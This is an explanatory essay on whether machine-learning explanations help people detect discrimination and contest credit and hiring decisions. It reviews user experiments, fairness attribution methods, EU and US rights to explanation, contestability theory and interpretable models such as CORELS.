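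Some models used sex as a feature, while others used university instead, and several of the universities were women's colleges. Each participant judged ten applicants, and the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. Some participants saw only the predictions, while others also saw a chart of each feature's contribution, which was faithful because it came directly from the model's coefficients.

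After the first ten applicants, every participant learned that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those with a university model also learned which universities were associated with women. All participants then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the estimated changes. The parity ratio is women's approval rate divided by men's.

| What changed | Bias came through | Rating of model's fairness (1 to 5) | Approval of women | Parity ratio |
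|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | Sex | −0.89 | −13 points | −0.13 |
| Explanations added | University | +0.11 (not significant) | −7 points | −0.10 |
| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | Sex | −0.01 (not significant) | +8 points | +0.09 (not significant) |
| Bias disclosed to people with explanations | University | −0.43 | +7 points | +0.10 |
| Bias and link to sex disclosed to people with explanations | University | −0.66 | +10 points | +0.16 |

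Explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used sex. People who saw explanations rated the model as less fair and were about 33 percentage points more likely to give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. But they also approved fewer women than people who saw no explanations. When the bias came through university, explanations did not help people notice it, and those who saw them again approved fewer women.

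Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Without explanations, they judged the universities by their own impressions. With explanations, some rated women's colleges as the model did and wrote that an applicant "didn't go to a good college". One participant still trusted the model after learning of the bias: "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others tried to ignore sex when they saw it in the chart, but too few did so to change the overall result.

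Explanations also raised participants' estimated accuracy, by four percentage points with the models that used sex and two with those that used university. But Goyal and colleagues had built a difference between men and women into the data, so anyone who adopted the model's bias would tend to look more accurate, and a bank that measured only accuracy would have counted the explanations as a success.

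Disclosing the bias and its link to sex seems to have undone most of the damage, but people who had both explanations and full disclosure were not significantly fairer in their decisions than people who had neither (a difference of 0.03 in the parity ratio). The before-and-after comparison is also weaker evidence than the comparison between people with and without explanations, because everyone heard about the bias before the second round. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from having just answered a question about whether the model was fair to both sexes. The participants were not professional lenders, though in every condition they treated men and women more equally than the model did.

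#### Two models with the same predictions

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, kept the predictions the same and changed only the explanations. They asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The study's two models got the same eight biographies right. Their six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes. They labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

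One model relied on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". A third of the participants saw highlights from the first model, a third saw highlights from the second, and the rest saw none.

People rated the model explained with job-related words at 3.53 out of 5 for fairness and the model explained with gendered words at 2.54, although the two models treated the men and women in the study identically. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that they also overruled the gendered model more often, by 4.5 percentage points, but this didn't make them more accurate. Participants decided 59.5% of cases correctly without explanations, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not significant.

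Explanations did change how errors were distributed between men and women. Without them, participants mistook about 41% of the women professors for teachers and 22% of the men, a gap of 19 points. With gendered words highlighted, the gap fell to about 10 points, partly because participants made more mistakes about men. They had not become better at recognising wrong predictions. With job-related words highlighted, the gap widened because participants followed the same stereotyped predictions more closely.

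#### Explanations of race in criminal justice

Some types of explanation expose direct bias better than others. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 Americans to judge predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. One version of the model was trained on the original data, which had a known racial bias, and the other on data processed to reduce that bias. Each participant judged six defendants, including two whose predictions were so close to the borderline that changing the defendant's race could reverse them.

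Participants rated the original version as less fair, and they also rated predictions that depended on race as less fair. They saw one of four types of explanation:

- the weight of each feature in the model
- the reoffending rates of groups in the training data
- the outcomes of similar defendants
- the changes that would have reversed the prediction

The last type, a counterfactual explanation, best distinguished the defendants for whom race was decisive from the rest. It showed explicitly when changing a defendant's race would have changed the prediction, whereas the list of weights was the same for everyone.

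But counterfactual explanations had this effect only on people who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of participants considered using race fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the biased version as less fair. The difference between types of explanation is also somewhat tentative, because the advantage of counterfactual explanations for the biased model became statistically significant only after Dodge and colleagues took participants' views on using race into account.

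Like relevance scores, counterfactual explanations that change only the protected attribute miss bias that runs through a proxy. If the first bank declined a woman, changing the sex on her file but not her university would not change the decision.

A biased model may also keep influencing people after they stop using it. Goyal and colleagues describe a rental housing experiment, published by Xinru Wang and colleagues in 2023, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they could no longer see the model's predictions.

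### Explaining the gap instead of the decision

Defenders of relevance scores can reply that the problem lies in what the scores are used to explain. Begley and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to the difference in average output between two groups rather than to the output for one applicant. For each set of features, they calculate how large the difference would be if only those features had their real values and the others varied at random. The scores add up to the model's demographic parity gap.

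This gives sensible results for both invented banks. At the first, the gap is 0.6 and is attributed entirely to university. At the second, the gap is 0 because the contributions of credit score and sex cancel out. If the bank has as many male as female applicants and 30% of each group have credit scores between 50 and 60, credit score contributes 0.3 in men's favour and sex contributes 0.3 in women's favour. Begley and colleagues found a similar balance in the census data after adjusting their model to bring men's and women's outcomes closer together. Sex and family relationship almost exactly offset marital status and the other features.

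Shifting credit from one feature to another cannot hide the gap, because the scores must still add up to it. However, the bank needs to know its applicants' sex to calculate the scores, and with that information it can find the gap by counting approvals. The scores are mainly useful for identifying which features to investigate. In the original census model, for example, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature, and also contributed a good deal to unfairness. The bank would still have to decide whether using marital status was legitimate. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* likewise presents the method as a way to explain whichever measure of fairness the user has already chosen.

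*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) proposes comparing the explanations that men and women receive. It defines equal treatment as the same distribution of explanations in both groups, and finds that this does not always coincide with equal outcomes. Both banks would fail this test. At the first, university has a score of 0.3 for every man but −0.7 for most women. At the second, sex pushes men's and women's outputs in opposite directions. The test can therefore detect a proxy even when sex itself has a score of zero, but the second bank would fail even if separate cut-offs were the only way to treat equally risky applicants alike.

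Such scores can also guide repairs to training data. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses them to choose which parts to alter, on the theory that the features most responsible for unfair treatment of individuals also tend to carry information about the protected attribute.

### Disclosing proxies and following leads

Another response is to tell loan officers about a proxy, and the experiment by Goyal and colleagues gives this some support. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but was not sure, and did not know how to read the chart for bias. A note on the screen could have resolved that doubt. But some participants could not remember which universities were which even after full disclosure, so a bank would do better to put the warning next to the feature than in a training session.

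Disclosure works only if someone has found the proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* offers a framework that checks each feature separately for a link with a protected attribute, then adjusts the inputs to weaken that link. This would catch the women's colleges, but it could miss two features that reveal little about an applicant's sex separately and a lot together. If the bank already knows about a proxy, it has to explain why it is warning its staff instead of changing the model. Goyal and colleagues answer that an organisation may have bought access to a model it cannot alter, and that attempts to remove bias sometimes only hide it.

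The most defensible use of relevance scores, for discrimination as for other faults in a model, is to find leads for a later test. If the applicant's university has a relevance score of −0.7 in many declined applications, an inspector can ask which universities are involved, who attends them, and whether those applicants repay less often.

### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation method can itself treat groups unequally. Suppose a bank explains a neural model with a simpler model that reproduces 95% of its decisions. If 90% of applicants are men, the simpler model could match 97% of the decisions about men but only 77% of those about women. A woman would then be more than seven times as likely as a man to receive an explanation based on a decision the bank's model did not make.

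Explanations can be less faithful for a small group without anyone intending it, because when a program fits the simpler model to all applicants at once, errors on that group add little to the total error. Deck and colleagues cite Aparna Balagopalan, Jessica Dai and their colleagues, who argued in two 2022 papers that such differences are themselves a form of unfairness. More robust ways of fitting the simpler model can narrow the difference in some settings, but probably not in all. A bank should therefore report how faithful its explanations are for each group, not just on average.

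The paper by Begley and colleagues is about explaining gaps in outcomes. It does not show that explanations are systematically worse for minorities, although Popoola and Sheppard credit it with that finding. Popoola and Sheppard's own survey separates two problems that are easy to confuse. An explanation can be less faithful for one group, or it can be faithful and show that the model's reasoning differs between groups. In their example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, but it counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. Demographic parity could hold across the bank's customers, but if both applicants later took on the same extra debt, only one might lose access to credit.

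Popoola and Sheppard conclude that explanations calculated after the fact cannot certify that a model reasons fairly, because the available data fit more than one causal account. This is a strong objection to using relevance scores as proof of fairness, but a much weaker one to using them as leads. They add that equally faithful explanations may not be equally useful. An applicant who reads the bank's language poorly could receive the same accurate list as everyone else and be unable to act on it. Popoola and Sheppard know of no existing measure that would record this difference.

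## Whether explanations help people contest decisions

An inspector who suspects that a model discriminates can test it, but an applicant turned down by a bank cannot. Applicants depend on what the law requires the bank to tell them, and they then have to persuade someone to reverse the decision.

### What the law promises

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Another article entitles them to "meaningful information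 about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in its preamble, which is not binding, so lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, found her not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled this information inadequate. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the firm had done enough, although it had told CK nothing more.

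When CK went back to court, an expert advised the judges that she should receive the data the firm held on her, its formula, the value it gave to each factor, and a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. With that list she could check whether the firm had described its method truthfully.

The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", so that they can respond to an automated decision and contest it. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied". It must do this even if the model is complex, and sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

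The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, not just a plausible one. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the data about her had been different. This information is close to a counterfactual explanation, and a list of relevance scores would not provide it.

The GDPR right covers only decisions made without real human involvement. In December 2023 the same court extended its reach in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But the right does not apply if a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other evidence. Several other laws partly overlap with the GDPR right.

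| Law | Who can use it | What they can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | People seriously affected by a decision that a computer makes alone | An explanation, and usually human review | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People seriously affected by a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system, even if a human makes it | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 or December 2027 (disputable) |
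| EU Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 | Consumers whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically | An explanation, a chance to respond, and human review | 20 November 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Applicants whom a lender turns down | The specific main reasons | Already in force |
| California privacy regulations | People subject to significant decisions with little or no human involvement | Information about the system's logic and its use in their case | 1 January 2027 |

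Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system (Prighter, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*), but its start date is unclear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment and employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for these uses is December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

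The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use the right to an explanation before December 2027. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides an equivalent right, so borrowers may rely mostly on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

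American law requires a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons, such as too much debt for the applicant's income, and not just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the rules suggests giving no more than four reasons. Another federal law lets the applicant get a free copy of the credit report behind the refusal and dispute any errors in it. Neither law gives the applicant a general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Under California's new rules, people will often get such a review, because a business that offers an appeal to a human reviewer doesn't have to let people opt out of automated decisions. But the rules exempt most of the data that banks use for consumer loans, so they will probably matter more to job applicants.

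None of these laws specifies an explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods on how well their properties fit the Act. For Article 86, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, ahead of Anchors (a method that produces if-then rules) with 0.68. They asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, then revised every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that a high rating does not prove compliance. SHAP's ratings also seem too high, since it got full marks for crediting only features that contribute, although some versions of it can credit a feature that the model never uses. Nobody in the study tried to use the explanations to contest a decision.

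### Changing your circumstances or changing the decision

Suppose a bank tells two declined applicants that each would have got the loan with £4,000 less debt. The first accepts that she cannot afford the loan at present, so she pays off £4,000 and applies again. This is recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances so that a later decision is favourable. The second believes that he could have repaid the loan all along and wants the bank to reverse its refusal, which is contestation. The bank's message shows the first applicant what to change, but it gives the second no reason to think that the bank was wrong.

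To produce such a message, software searches for the smallest change to the application that would alter the decision. Somebody has to define "smallest", and there is no neutral way to decide whether £4,000 of debt is a bigger change than a year in a job. Many counterfactual explanations are also true at once. The first applicant might have got the loan with less debt, more income, or a little of each.

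An explanation meant to help a rejected applicant get a different decision should recommend changes that the applicant can make. Telling a job applicant that they would have got an interview if they were three years younger doesn't help them get one. Changing one feature may also change another, as a higher income can increase savings, so advice that treats them as independent can recommend more change than necessary. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues therefore proposed recommending actions instead of changes to individual features, using a causal model to work out what else each action would change.

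*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that good recourse should change the outcome as well as the decision, so that the applicant gets the loan and also repays it. A borrower who improves their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit may get the loan, but is no more likely to repay it.

People need different information to contest a decision than to get a better one next time. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that the most useful counterfactuals for contesting a decision often concern features that people cannot easily change, such as race or age. An applicant cannot act on "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", but it would be very useful in a complaint. The interests of the two sides may also conflict more when a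 decision is contested. A bank has little to lose by helping someone qualify for a loan next year, but it may not want to help them prove that it made a mistake.

### When an explanation looks wrong

In 2018 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas gave what Freiesleben and colleagues consider the most detailed account of how explanations could help people contest decisions. On this account, an explanation exposes an error when it clashes with people's intuitions. If an explanation showed that asking the bank for more money improved someone's chance of getting a loan from its model, most people would suspect an error.

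Freiesleben and colleagues found such a case in a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, and looked for the refused applicant who was closest to approval. This person had asked to borrow 1,344 and would have been approved if they had asked for 1,382. The tree classified 68% of the test cases correctly. Approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate, because 70% of the borrowers were good risks.

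Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the clash is weak evidence against the refusal, although it looks strong. Their argument depends on what it means for a decision to be wrong. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know who they are, so it might lend only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. It cannot know these chances exactly either, so it uses a model's estimates. Errors can therefore arise at four levels.

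| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges the person | The bank refuses someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what the person's features justify | Of people with these features, 85% repay, but the model estimates 70% and the bank refuses |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gets the decision wrong for some similar application | The refusal is right, but the model would wrongly approve someone slightly different |
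| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar application | The model estimates 60% instead of 70%, and refusal is right either way |

Someone who wants a decision reversed needs to show an error at one of the first two levels. A decision can rest on such an error and still have a good outcome. In the second example, 15% of the people with those features would default, so refusing them would turn out well even though the bank relied on a bad estimate.

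At all four levels, an applicant contests a decision by appealing to the bank's own aims. An applicant cannot use these levels to argue that an 80% threshold is too strict, or that the bank should ignore an accurate predictor because it discriminates. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people may also contest decisions on such grounds, but their theorems do not cover these challenges.

#### Why a clash proves so little

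A counterfactual explanation can clash with the intuition that a bank should treat very similar people alike. If the applicant who asked for 1,344 and an otherwise identical one who asked for 1,382 should get the same decision, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but that mistake may be approving one applicant rather than rejecting the other.

An applicant who contests a refusal can find a real error in the model that does not help their case. Suppose that an applicant's true chance of repayment equals a single feature, x, but the model estimates it as 2x when x is below 0.5. The bank lends when the estimate is above 0.5. An applicant with x = 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused, while one with x = 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. Both true chances are below 0.5, so the bank should have refused both applicants, and correcting the error would not change the first applicant's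 result.

LIME's scores can clash with people's intuitions about which way a feature should push a decision. For the German applicant, LIME gave the amount requested a positive score, as if asking for more made repayment more likely. Suppose the true chances of repaying loans of 1,300, 1,400 and 1,500 are 40%, 35% and 30%, and the model has them backwards, at 30%, 35% and 40%. The applicant is right that the model gets the effect of loan size wrong. But a bank that lends only when the chance of repayment is above 50% should still refuse all three loans, so the clash shows that the estimates are inaccurate, not that refusing the loan was wrong. Even this conclusion requires LIME's straight line to fit the model closely enough near the applicant. Otherwise, the wrong sign may come from LIME instead of the model.

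SHAP is even less useful for this purpose. Its scores depend on the model's outputs for inputs very different from the applicant's, so Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that even a version adapted to counterfactuals could reliably detect an inaccurate estimate for inputs close to the applicant's.

Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches for a short rule that almost guarantees the model's decision for similar applicants. One rule for the German data was that the model refused applicants who had a low rating for their current account and wanted a loan of more than 31 months. It held for all 83 training cases it covered. Such a rule can conflict with the intuition that some fact is a good enough reason to approve a loan, for example that people with enough savings should get long loans. Ten training cases fell under both the rule and this intuition. If the intuition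 is right, the model was wrong about those ten, but this doesn't help an applicant with little in savings.

If enough savings really are sufficient grounds for approval, the bank is wrong to refuse an applicant who has them. The applicant can contest the refusal without seeing an Anchor, because they already know their savings and the bank's decision. The difficulty is convincing the bank that those savings are enough for approval.

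Intuitions are often mistaken. A bank has a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old applicant differently from an 18-year-old, even if they are otherwise identical. An applicant with a very high income may have irregular self-employment, which can make repayment less certain. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the intuition is right, so their results are a best case for explanations.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

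Freiesleben and colleagues think that, by the bank's own standards, three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: disagreement between equally good models, wrong data about the applicant, and relevant facts the model did not consider.

#### Disagreement between equally good models

Suppose a bank trains its model 100 times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights, and all 100 versions meet its accuracy standard. The bank then runs one applicant's file through each version. The output is an approval from 35 of them and a refusal from the other 65.

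Given the applicant's features and the bank's threshold, either approval or refusal is correct. If approval is correct, the 65 models that refuse are wrong, and if refusal is correct, the 35 that approve are wrong. At least 35 models are therefore wrong, so the estimated lower bound on the chance of error is 0.35. In general, if p is the share of models that approve, the bound is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

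The theorem assumes that the bank's model is a random draw from the same process as the other models, and that the bank recorded the applicant's features correctly. To estimate the bound, the bank must also draw the other models independently. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the bank should choose them without reference to the applicant's file, and that the argument fails if the bank has good reason to think its model is better than the rest.

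Small samples make the bound look lower than it is, on average. If approval and refusal are equally common among all the models the process could produce, the true bound is 0.5. If a bank trains only two models, there is a 50% chance that they agree, which gives an estimate of 0, and otherwise the estimate is 0.5, so the average estimate is 0.25.

An applicant should be careful not to treat the figure as the chance that this particular refusal was wrong. It is the chance that the training process produces a model that is wrong about them, before anyone knows whether that model approves or refuses. If refusal is correct, the mistaken models are the 35 that approve, and the bank did not use one of those.

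The bound can also never exceed 0.5, so it cannot show that a decision is more likely to be wrong than right. The bound would be the same if 65 models approved and 35 refused, although the applicant would then have a much better complaint. A bank that reports disagreement should therefore state how many models approved and how many refused.

Agreement among the models would not prove the bank right either. All 100 might refuse because they learned from the same biased records, and the bound would then be 0.

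Disagreement between a bank's models is a good reason for a person to look at the applicant's file again. I don't think it is enough to reverse the decision, although a bank could make it a policy to give applicants the benefit of the doubt in such cases.

#### Wrong data

A bank searching public records might find a court judgment against someone else with the applicant's name. If the applicant proves the mistake, and the model approves them once the bank corrects the file, they have a very strong case for reversing the rejection. This argument assumes that the model decides correctly when its data are correct, which the bank can hardly deny while it still uses the model.

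An explanation might reveal an error in the records behind a decision, but only by luck. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, she may notice that hers is already lower. If it tells her instead that she would have qualified with a larger deposit, which may also be true, she learns nothing about the mistake. Showing her the file and asking whether it is right would be simpler and more reliable.

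Freiesleben and colleagues would also let applicants run the model on a limited number of altered inputs. Before spending time collecting documents, Aisha could then check whether the correct ratio would have changed the decision.

#### Facts the model did not consider

A model's decision can be justified by a person's recorded features and still be wrong about that person, because the model has no other information about them. A student whom a detection program flags for cheating might be able to show early drafts and a version history. A loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month.

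Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem in support of using such evidence. According to the theorem, a bank using an ideal model that includes the extra facts would make no more mistakes on average than if it used an ideal model without them. This is too general as stated. It holds if the bank lends whenever repayment is more likely than default, but it can fail if the bank requires a different probability of repayment.

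More information about applicants can increase the number of people a bank misjudges, even though it cannot raise the bank's expected costs. Suppose the bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and 162 of 200 similar applicants would repay. That is 81%, so the bank lends to them all and makes 38 mistakes. Now suppose a new fact divides them into two groups of 100, with 79 people who would repay in the first and 83 in the second. The bank refuses the first group, including the 79 who would have repaid, and lends to the second, where 17 default. Its mistakes rise from 38 to 96. The bank is still slightly better off by its own standards, because an 80% threshold makes sense only if a default costs it about four times as much as a missed good loan.

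In practice, the bank has no model that includes the new job, so the bank and the applicant end up negotiating over how much the job matters. Applicants will also submit only the facts that help them, and a sensible bank will take that into account. The evidence deserves most weight when the model is not very accurate or its prediction for the applicant is uncertain.

#### Whether people can demand this evidence

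Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Europeans may already have a right to all three kinds of evidence under the GDPR. The argument is easiest to make for wrong data, because the Court of Justice confirmed in CK's case that people can check the data held about them, and treated this as separate from the right to an explanation. The right to express a point of view gives people a chance to present overlooked facts, but does not oblige a company to accept them.

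The case for requiring companies to report disagreement between models is weaker. Freiesleben and colleagues rely partly on the regulation's preamble, under which companies should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. Requiring a bank to train 100 models and report how their predictions split would go far beyond that. They acknowledge the cost, and the risk that applicants could extract business secrets by querying a model. They reply that a company that cannot give people the means to contest a decision should perhaps not automate it.

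### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about explanations, partly because they set a lower standard. They ask only whether explanations can provide enough evidence to trigger a review, which is less than the evidence needed to overturn a decision. The clash over the German applicant's loan might well meet that standard. It does not show that the refusal was wrong, but a bank whose model favors slightly larger loans has good reason to check.

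Huang and Grote find that counterfactual explanations work best against direct discrimination. Suppose an employer rejects Kenji, and its software reports that he would have been hired with another year of experience. Perhaps he would also have been hired if he were white, but the software will leave this out if it reports only the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Huang and Grote think Kenji should be able to rely on any counterfactual that changes a forbidden feature, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

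But someone has to find the counterfactual that reveals the discrimination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. To rule out discrimination, the employer would have to check every combination of forbidden features. With three features there are seven combinations, and with ten there are 1,023. As the women's college example showed, even a complete check would miss discrimination through a proxy.

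Explanations can also help someone show that a generally accurate model is wrong about them, if they know enough. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual reason for the prediction does not apply. The explanation helps him only because he knows about iron, anaemia and his own condition, and can connect them.

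A company that chooses which counterfactual to send can choose one that reveals nothing awkward. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking". As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects ask the questions. Each person could query the model a limited number of times, and a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the system would help them decide what to ask. Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder whom several employers turned down, could have asked whether a better result on the personality test would have got him an interview.

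The limit on queries makes it harder to reconstruct the model or infer other people's private information. But a person may run out of queries before finding the one that matters. Case workers would reduce this risk but add to the cost. Applicants could also use what they learn to game the system, and those who are already well off would probably be best at it. Huang and Grote do not estimate the costs and have not tested the proposal on real applicants.

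Their proposal is nevertheless close to the limited queries that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, and to the earlier advice that inspectors run the model on inputs they choose.

### Explanations as the start of an appeal

An explanation can still be useful if it leads to better evidence. Suppose a bank tells a declined applicant that she would have got the loan with £4,000 less debt. She thinks she owes less than the bank assumes, asks for her file, and finds that it still lists a car loan she paid off last year. The bank corrects the record, runs the model again and approves her. The explanation led her to check her debts, although it didn't itself show that the bank was wrong. If her file had contained hundreds of entries, she might not have found the error without it.

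An explanation helps an applicant contest a decision only if the applicant can see the file, someone has the authority to change the decision, and the applicant thinks an appeal is worthwhile. Explanations can make an appeal seem less worthwhile, as they did in the experiment on court rulings.

CK's case involved the kind of conflict that Selbst and Barocas had in mind. The information from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone company had refused her because it was supposedly poor. The Vienna court took this as a sign that Dun & Bradstreet's account was untrue, though the conflict did not prove that she would have paid her bills. The Court of Justice held that if the two results differed, the firm had to explain why. Because the Court of Justice only interprets the law, her case then went back to Vienna for a decision, more than five years after the first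 court had ruled in her favour.

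## Other ways to earn trust and show fairness

A bank that cannot rely on relevance scores to answer its critics could switch to a model that people can read, or keep its neural model and publish how different groups fare under it. It could also submit to outside audits, hear appeals, and use a language model to write a reason for each recommendation.

| Approach | What it shows | Who can use it | What it leaves out |
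|---|---|---|---|
| A readable model | The exact rule behind every decision | Anyone who can follow the rule, including the applicant | Whether the rule is a good one |
| Tests of outcomes | Whether groups or matched applicants get different decisions | The bank, auditors and regulators | Why the bank declined one person |
| Audit, records and appeal | Whether the bank keeps to its procedures and corrects mistakes | The public, and people who appeal | How the model produced its output |
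| Reasons written by a language model | A readable account of one decision | Anyone | Whether the account is true |

### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that institutions should use models people can follow instead of explaining opaque ones. A separate explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because then a bank could discard the model and use the explanation. If the two agree on 90% of the bank's applicants, the explanation is wrong about one in ten, and nobody knows which ones.

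An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data. An approximation that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, and a defendant would wrongly conclude that the model used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, the commercial program for predicting reoffending, depended on race.

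Rudin's main example of a readable model came from CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three kinds of people:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- people of any age with more than three prior offences

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. According to Rudin, the resulting model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of those facts, about 73% of forms will contain an error, compared with 3% of forms that ask for only three facts.

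Anyone can read the list and object to it. A 19-year-old man with no record can see that the model would have cleared a woman with the same history. A judge can see that the model does not use the seriousness of the current offence, and allow for that. But the list includes no justification for its rules. Young men may get arrested more often because they commit more crimes or because the police stop them more, and CORELS would produce the same rules either way.

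The comparison with COMPAS also does not show that three rules can match a neural model, only that they can evidently match a secret commercial product. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it.

#### The dispute about accuracy

Rudin calls it a "myth" that readable models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or number of convictions, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Being able to read a model can also help people improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

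Mumuni and Mumuni take the more traditional view that there is generally a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They concede that simple models are competitive on simpler problems, so the disagreement is partly about which problems are typical.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested both views on two public policy tasks in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. For both tasks they assumed that the authority could deal with only a quarter of the cases. So besides accuracy, they measured precision, the share of correct predictions among the cases the model flagged in its top quarter.

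| Task | Measure | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students | Precision in the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses | Precision in the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

A county that inspected 5,000 flagged houses would find about 350 additional expensive ones by using the opaque model. This difference does not show in overall accuracy, because that measure also counts the many easy cases that no assessor would visit. However, all three opaque models combined large numbers of decision trees, and none was neural.

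Newer studies cover more datasets but leave the same gap. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but only with one another. For predicting quantities, such as prices, the best methods were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and Explainable Boosting Machines, which learn a separate curve for each feature. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, no method was consistently best. The paper also cites work by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a trade-off, though mainly for models that learn a curve for each feature.

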